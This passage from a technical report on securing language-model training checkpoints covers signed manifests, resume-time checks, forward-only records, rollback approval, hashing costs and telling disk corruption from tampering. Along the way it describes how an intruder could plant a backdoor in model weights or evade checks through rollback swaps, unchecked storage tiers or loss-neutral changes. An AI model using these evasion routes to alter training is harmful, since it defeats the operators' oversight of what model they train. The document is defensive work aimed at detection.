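| 10 | 10% |
| 100 | 63% |
| 459 | 99% |

Random checks are likely to find poisoned data because it usually affects many updates, but they would probably miss a backdoor that an intruder writes into the weights in a single step.

*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) adds a check at every step that addresses part of this problem. The system computes a short fingerprint of the weights before and after each update and adds both to a signed chain. If someone changes the weights between two updates, the fingerprint after one update won't match the fingerprint before the next. In tests on a 100-million-parameter model, the fingerprints detected random changes to the weights almost every time. Detecting a change hidden inside an update still depends on the random checks, which covered 1% of updates in the tests.

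Their system increased training time by up to 19% for a 2-billion-parameter model on two GPUs. The same overhead would add about ten days to a 54-day run, although nobody has tested the system at that scale. Repeating 1% of the updates on separate machines would cost less. For a 54-day run on 16,384 GPUs, that is about 212,000 GPU-hours, or $425,000 at the price assumed earlier. As with Checkmate's shadow copies, the comparison between the repeated and original updates would have to tolerate small rounding differences.

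Repeating the run cannot reveal a backdoor in the approved code or poisoned data in the approved dataset, because a faithful repetition gives the same bad result. A separate signer can therefore confirm that the run was carried out as specified, but not that the approved code and data were safe.

The signer also has to be separate from the training code in practice. The fast version of Liu and Sharma's system runs its signing program beside the untrusted training code and hides the key in obfuscated software. They assume that an attacker can't extract or modify this software, which is a bold assumption when the attacker controls the machine's memory and storage. A company that trains its own models can avoid this assumption by running the signer on different machines, under administrators who have no access to the training cluster.

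## Checking a checkpoint before training resumes

A signature protects a run only if the resuming job checks it. Most jobs resume unattended, so each needs a fixed procedure that stops the job, rather than just issuing a warning, when something is wrong.

### The steps of the check

The procedure below assumes that the operator keeps a small record of the latest approved checkpoint outside the checkpoint store, where the training job can't edit it.

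1. Read the expected run, attempt number, step and root digest from the outside record. This stops an attacker who edits the pointer file, puts back an older checkpoint or uploads a false one with a higher step number.
2. Fetch the signed statement and the manifest. Check the signature with a public key that came with the approved software, compare the statement's fields with the outside record, and hash the manifest to confirm the root digest. This stops a forged manifest and a genuine checkpoint from another run.
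3. Compare the manifest with the files the job is about to load, and reject the checkpoint if any are missing, repeated or unlisted. This stops an attacker who deletes a shard so that part of the model keeps its random starting values, or who adds a file that the loader would pick up by itself.
4. On each rank, copy the shards, the map of tensor locations and the small state files into private memory, hash those copies and compare the digests with the manifest. This stops changed weights, optimizer state and counters, as well as genuine shards from another step.
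5. Decode the same bytes with a loader that can't run code. This stops a malicious payload that was already in the checkpoint when the signer signed it.
6. Exchange the run, attempt, step, root digest and previous statement's digest among all ranks, and stop unless they are identical everywhere. This stops an attacker who gives some ranks one genuine checkpoint and the rest another.
7. Add an entry for the resume to an outside log, then start training. The entry stops no attack, but investigators can later see which stretch of training began from which checkpoint.

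The signature in step 2 adds protection if an attacker changes the root digest in the outside record, because they would also need the signing key to get a tampered checkpoint accepted.

Software has to check a checkpoint's digest before decoding the file. Jeon's software instead loads the file and checks the tensor shapes before comparing digests. That order is fine for catching disk errors, but any code in a malicious pickle file would already have run.

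In Jeon's results, 393 of 400 files with flipped bits loaded without an error, so a successful load is weak evidence that a checkpoint is intact. Tensor digests caught 387 of the 400, presumably missing the rest because those flips hit parts of the file outside the tensors. File digests caught all 400. A resume check should therefore cover whole files, even if the run also keeps a digest for each tensor.

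The first three steps involve little data, so a launcher outside the training cluster can do them once and pass the manifest to the ranks. The next two run on the training machines, where an intruder who controls one machine could skip them and load false data for that machine's eight shards out of 2,048. But the same intruder could also let the checks run properly and then change the weights in GPU memory.

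### A record that only moves forward

If an attacker replaces the latest checkpoint with an older signed one, the older one still passes every hash and signature check because its data hasn't changed. Comparing the ranks won't reveal the swap either if they all load the same old checkpoint. Only the outside record in step 1 can reveal it, so an attacker must not be able to roll that record back.

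TierCheck already has a watermark that only rises, which is the newest version whose full checkpoint every machine has written to remote storage. Han and colleagues use it to decide when ranks may delete older copies. Rank 0 keeps the watermark and sends it to the other ranks. This arrangement works for crashes, but an intruder who controlled rank 0 could announce any value.

The simplest secure record is one row in a database outside the cluster. The signer updates it with a condition, such as "change the step to 5,100 if it is now 5,000", and the database checks the condition and makes the change in a single operation. A delayed or repeated request to set the step to 5,000 then fails. A database administrator can still edit the row directly or restore last week's backup.

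An append-only log stores every entry in a hash tree. Anyone who has kept an earlier root of the tree can ask for a short proof that the current log still contains all the earlier entries in the same order. However, a dishonest log operator could present an old copy that lacks recent entries, because the earlier entries form a valid log by themselves. A newly started machine has no saved root, so the job has to check the log against a recent root from an independent witness.

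A hardware counter is a number in a security chip that can go up but not down, even if someone restores every disk to an earlier state. It can't hold a digest, so each signed statement has to include the counter's value. The signer stores a statement with the value n + 1 and then raises the counter from n to n + 1. If the power fails between these steps, the newest statement's value is one higher than the counter's, and the check has to allow for that.

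| Record | What prevents a move backwards | Who could still cause one | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database row | the condition on each update | a database administrator | keeps no history |
| Append-only log | proof that the new log extends the old one | a log operator, if the job has no recent root | needs independent witnesses |
| Hardware counter | the chip can't count down | anyone who can approve a replacement chip | depends on one device |

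For most runs, a database row and a log run by different administrators are probably enough. The job reads the row and checks it against the log, so an attacker has to tamper with both. A hardware counter is worth the extra work mainly when the operator doesn't want to trust any administrator.

The signer should update the record after the commit. If it updated the record first, a crash between the two steps could leave the record pointing to a checkpoint that never finished. When the update comes last, such a crash leaves the record one checkpoint behind, but the job can keep that progress by accepting a newer committed checkpoint whose signed statement links back to the recorded one.

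### Authorizing a deliberate rollback

Operators who go back after a loss spike want exactly what the freshness check forbids. The solution is to add a new entry that approves the older state, and never to lower the record itself. In this example, the run saves every 100 steps:

| Entry | Attempt | Step | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1 | 4,000 | ordinary save |
| 50 | 1 | 5,000 | ordinary save, just before a loss spike |
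| 51 | 2 | 4,000 | two operators approve a rollback |
| 52 | 2 | 4,100 | ordinary save |

The step falls at entry 51, but the entry and attempt numbers keep rising. The check compares attempts first and steps second. If an attacker later restores the checkpoint from entry 50, the job rejects it because attempt 1 is over, even though the checkpoint's step is higher than 4,100.

The approval should name the run, the root digest of the older checkpoint, the new configuration and the current entry number, which is 50 here. The record accepts the approval only while 50 is the latest entry, so nobody can reuse it later. Two people should sign it with keys kept outside the training cluster. Requiring their signatures needn't slow a run down much, because staff seldom have to intervene in a large run.

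### Changes between the check and the use

A job can easily load different bytes from the ones it hashed. For example, if someone points one of Google Cloud's restore links at another file after a checker has approved the original, the loader follows the link and reads unverified data.

If the job opens the file once and uses that open file for both checking and loading, changing the link afterwards has no effect. Another process could still write new data into the open file. Pinning an object's version in a storage bucket avoids that problem, but only until the job downloads the object to a place where others can write.

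Many loaders map a checkpoint file into memory, so the operating system reads each part when a program needs it. When memory runs short, the operating system can discard a part that has already been hashed and read it again later from shared storage. The model then gets data from the second reading, which the hash did not check.

A buffer can also change after the check, because a process that shares its memory or a remote machine that still has a valid RDMA key can write to it. This is why step 4 calls for a private copy. If the manifest has digests for small chunks, the job needs to hold only a few chunks at a time.

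Some systems have one rank read a shard and send it to every other rank that needs the same data. The receiving ranks should hash what arrives and check it against the manifest, which they also have, so they don't have to trust the sender.

A stored check result can also become outdated. Jeon's software keeps a link named `latest_ok` to the newest checkpoint that passed its checks. The link is a convenient place to start looking for a usable checkpoint after a crash, but the file may have changed since the last check, so the job has to check it again at every resume.

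### Why the least-checked copy decides what the job loads

Recovery software usually tries the fastest copy first. TierCheck looks in the machine's own memory, then on the neighbouring machine, then on other machines with the same state, and finally in remote storage. Google's service reads from Cloud Storage only when the cluster has no copy left. AWS's checkpointless recovery first tries to get the state from healthy ranks and reads from storage if that fails.

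An attacker needs only one storage tier without a check. If the operator signs and checks only the copies in remote storage, a job that finds a replica on a peer loads it without checking a signature. If the operator checks only the replicas, an attacker with write access to remote storage can alter the copy there and then damage the replicas, and the job will automatically fall back to the altered copy.

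The remedy is to check every tier against the same root digest. This is easier in a system like TierCheck, which serializes each full checkpoint once and sends identical bytes to all three tiers, so one set of file digests covers them all.

The software also has to treat a false copy differently from a missing one. In AWS's documented procedure, the job falls back to storage whether a checksum fails or there are too few healthy replicas, so staff might never learn that one of the replicas was false.

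A missing file can also be a sign of tampering. TierCheck ignores any remote checkpoint that lacks a marker named `_COMMITTED`. An attacker who deleted the marker could make the job resume from an older checkpoint, and the newer one would look like an unfinished upload. To catch this, the job can compare the step it finds with the one in the outside record, then stop and raise an alarm if they differ.

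### What the check adds to a recovery

In TierCheck's 20-billion-parameter test, each GPU's part of the checkpoint was about 15.3 GB, and a full recovery from peer memory took about 18.2 seconds. The table adds a separate hashing pass at 2 GB per second per processor core, with all GPUs' parts hashed in parallel.

| Cores for each GPU | Hashing time | Full recovery with the check |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.7 s | 25.9 s |
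| 2 | 3.8 s | 22.0 s |
| 4 | 1.9 s | 20.1 s |

In a run like Llama 3's, with nearly eight unexpected interruptions a day, even the slowest option adds only about one minute a day, or 0.07% of the time. With one failure every 18 minutes, it adds about ten minutes a day. On 100,000 GPUs, that is 17,000 GPU-hours a day, or about $34,000 at $2 per GPU-hour.

The job can avoid almost all of this delay by hashing the data as it arrives. A transfer from a peer takes about 9.7 seconds, or 1.6 GB per second for each GPU, and one core can hash at that rate. Recovery from a machine's own memory takes about five seconds, so hashing needs two cores and a separate digest for each chunk. If hashing is at least as fast as the transfer, the check delays the resume only by the time it takes to hash the last chunk.

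A poor hash implementation that processes 0.33 GB per second on one core takes 46 seconds to hash 15.3 GB, which makes the recovery about three and a half times as long. An operator who finds the check too slow should first try better software or more cores. The signature, the database query and the exchange among ranks should add no more than a second or two because they involve so little data.

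### When a digest doesn't match

If the check fails, the ranks should stop before the first training step. Restarting the machines straight away would destroy evidence, because peer replicas and the contents of RAM disks are lost when a machine reboots. The recovery software should first copy the mismatched bytes, the manifest and the access logs to storage the job can't modify. It should also suspend the automatic deletion of old checkpoints and, on S3, put a legal hold on the stored versions.

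When a shard's digest doesn't match, the next step is to hash the shard again on a different machine, since a faulty processor or transfer could have caused the mismatch. If it still doesn't match, the job can look for a copy of the same checkpoint in another tier. If that copy has the right digest, the run can continue without losing progress. Otherwise, the job has to go back to an earlier verified checkpoint.

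Going back one half-hourly checkpoint on 16,384 GPUs uses 8,192 extra GPU-hours, which cost about $16,400. Leaving the cluster idle costs the same every half hour, so holding up the run for hours over one damaged shard would be wasteful. The operator can authorize the job in advance to go back one checkpoint while staff investigate.

A person needs to decide how to proceed when a signature is invalid or there is an attempt to load an outdated step, just as when several checkpoints fail. Resuming quickly in these cases could let an intruder who still has access regain control of the run.

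### Telling corruption from tampering

Published error rates roughly indicate how often a mismatch should occur without tampering. *Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake* (2026) cites a 2007 CERN study that found 128 MB of permanently corrupted data in about 97 petabytes written, a rate of 1.2 × 10⁻⁹. At that rate, a 5.67 TB checkpoint would contain about 6,800 corrupted bytes on average. If the 500 errors the study counted account for all the corrupted data, each affected about 256 KB on average, and about one checkpoint in 38 would contain an error.

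Storage systems have improved since then, and many now check their own data. Jeon cites a report from Google's Spanner database team, which detects and prevents silent corruption several times a week in exabytes of data. If that means three times a week per exabyte, the 4.1 petabytes of hourly checkpoints in the earlier storage example would have one such event about every year and a half. The storage system would catch most of these itself. On well-run modern storage, mismatches at the resume check should therefore be rare enough for staff to examine every one.

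Errors in computation are more common, but they usually don't cause a mismatch, because they happen before the job hashes the numbers. *Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake* also cites an analysis by Meta in which about one machine in 1,000 had silent data corruption. At that rate, a cluster of 2,048 machines would have about two affected machines. The usual estimate for large runs is one event every one or two weeks, or four to eight in 54 days, which is consistent with the six interruptions in Llama 3's run.

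The damage itself is often the best evidence. Digests for small chunks show where it is, and an intact copy shows what changed.

| Evidence | Suggests corruption | Suggests tampering |
|---|---|---|
| Location | one bit, one disk block or the end of a file | complete tensors with related functions |
| New values | zeros, invalid numbers or huge values | plausible weights |
| Manifest | unchanged, so it no longer matches the data | replaced to match the changed data |
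| Storage log | no write after the save | a later write or a new version |
| Repetition | the same drive or machine | the newest checkpoints on several systems |

The Qwen backdoor changed only six tensors, which hold 0.019% of the parameters. Only about one random error in 5,400 would land in those tensors, so damage to all six and nowhere else would be very hard to explain as an accident. A manifest that has changed to match the altered data is even clearer evidence of tampering, because a disk error can't produce a matching SHA-256 digest.

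Evidence that corruption was accidental is weaker than evidence of tampering, because an attacker can imitate a disk error by overwriting a block with zeros. The location of the errors can help identify the cause. Jeon cites a study of 1.53 million drives in which corrupted blocks tended to occur close together and at around the same time, so one corrupted shard is a good reason to check its neighbours on the same drive. A drive that passes a test may still be faulty. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025) explains that hidden defects in computing hardware often cause errors only under certain conditions or after enough stress. Storage hardware may behave similarly.

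### Why a smooth loss curve proves little

Once a run has resumed, staff naturally look at the loss. In *TrainSDC*, Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested how well the loss reveals errors in two small language models with 124 and 135 million parameters. Working on one component at a time, they flipped four bits in each of 100,000 values at 1% of the training steps and compared the loss with that of undisturbed runs.

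Queries and keys determine how strongly each token draws on others in the text. In these tests, errors in them had only a modest effect on the loss at first but left the largest difference at the end of training. Errors in most other parts of the forward computation caused bigger jumps in the loss that later training largely repaired, so the size of the initial jump was a poor guide to lasting harm.

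The researchers disturbed calculations during training rather than changing stored weights, so their result is indirect evidence about tampering. It seems likely to apply to tampering too, because an attacker can choose a change that barely affects the loss. The clearest example is a backdoor whose trigger never appears in the training data.

Crude changes are easier to see. Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026), in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, found that hardware errors can cause invalid numbers, short spikes in the loss and gradient size, and lasting differences in the parameters. In their tests on models with up to 1.3 billion parameters, repeating the latest step whenever a detector raised an alarm effectively limited the damage. This works for a passing hardware error but wouldn't help with an altered checkpoint, because the repeated step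 would start from the same altered state.

A better use of the training log is to compare steps that the run performs twice. If a job saves at step 5,000, fails at step 5,045 and resumes, it repeats 45 steps on the same data. The losses and gradient sizes should closely match those logged the first time. A stored optimizer average divided by 100 would show up within a step or two, because the updates would be too large. A small change to the weights could be impossible to distinguish from normal rounding differences, particularly if the job resumes on different machines.

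### Repeating parts of the training

Repeating random parts of the training can reveal changes that an intruder made before the first digest. *SciCheck* tested this on three kinds of network with 100,000 to 500,000 parameters. The verifier repeats ten random segments of 50 steps each and computes an error for each segment:

e = ‖ŵ − w′‖ / ‖ŵ − w‖

Here w is the weights at the start of the segment, w′ is the recorded weights at its end, and ŵ is the weights the verifier gets by repeating the segment. A segment the trainer computed honestly has an error close to 0, and a segment the trainer never computed has an error of 1.

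The verifier rejected every run in which the trainer had reversed the sign of at least 10% of the gradient values or corrupted at least 10% of the training examples. These changes affect every segment, so checking any ten segments would reveal them. When the trainer had invented the last 10% of a run, the verifier accepted 31–47% of the runs, depending on the network.

A single altered segment is much harder to find. If a run has 1,000 segments and one is false, the chance that ten different random segments all miss it is

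(999/1000) × (998/999) × … × (990/991) = 990/1000.

The chance of finding it is therefore 1%. Reaching 50% would mean repeating half the run.

A verifier can repeat a segment of training and still miss a small change. GPU rounding made one type of network hard to reproduce exactly, so the permitted error ranged from 0.05 to 0.84. In one case, the verifier accepted a run in which the trainer had computed only 35 of a segment's 50 steps, because the error of 0.58 was below the limit of 0.65. A backdoor that moved the weights much less than ordinary training would be even harder to catch.

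Complete verification took 1.5 to 2.3 times as long as retraining the model, mainly because the verifier also trained a reference model for a statistical test. An operator checking its own run could probably skip that test. Repeating segments took less than 1.5 seconds per run and, on its own, was about as accurate as complete verification.

The researchers also point out that their protocol doesn't require each segment to begin with the weights from the end of the previous one. Someone could therefore alter a checkpoint between two segments, and the verifier would accept the run even after repeating all 1,000 segments. Comparing the hashes on either side of each boundary fixes this without repeating any training. For stored checkpoints, it is more useful than the random checks because it detects every change made between the two hashes.

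Liu and Sharma's Training Witnesses, published in September 2026, makes a similar comparison after every update. It multiplies each weight matrix by a fixed set of random directions and hashes the results to get a fingerprint. The researchers changed selected parts of their smallest model, which has 100 million parameters, by 0.001% to 10%. The changes that escaped detection didn't alter the model's top predictions and barely affected its output. The fingerprint also caught the malicious changes that the researchers had optimized to avoid it.

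The mathematical guarantee is much weaker than these results. The fingerprint could miss a change to a few weights, and the system would then detect it only by repeating the right update and comparing one of the changed weights. It repeats 1% of updates and compares one random weight each time. If the fingerprint misses a change to 100 of 100 million weights, the guaranteed chance of detection is 0.01 × 100/100,000,000, or one in 100 million.

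For a saved checkpoint, the system also computes a cryptographic hash of all the weights, so it can detect even a single-bit change. The hash doesn't cover the stored optimizer state, which a resuming job would still have to check against the signed manifest.
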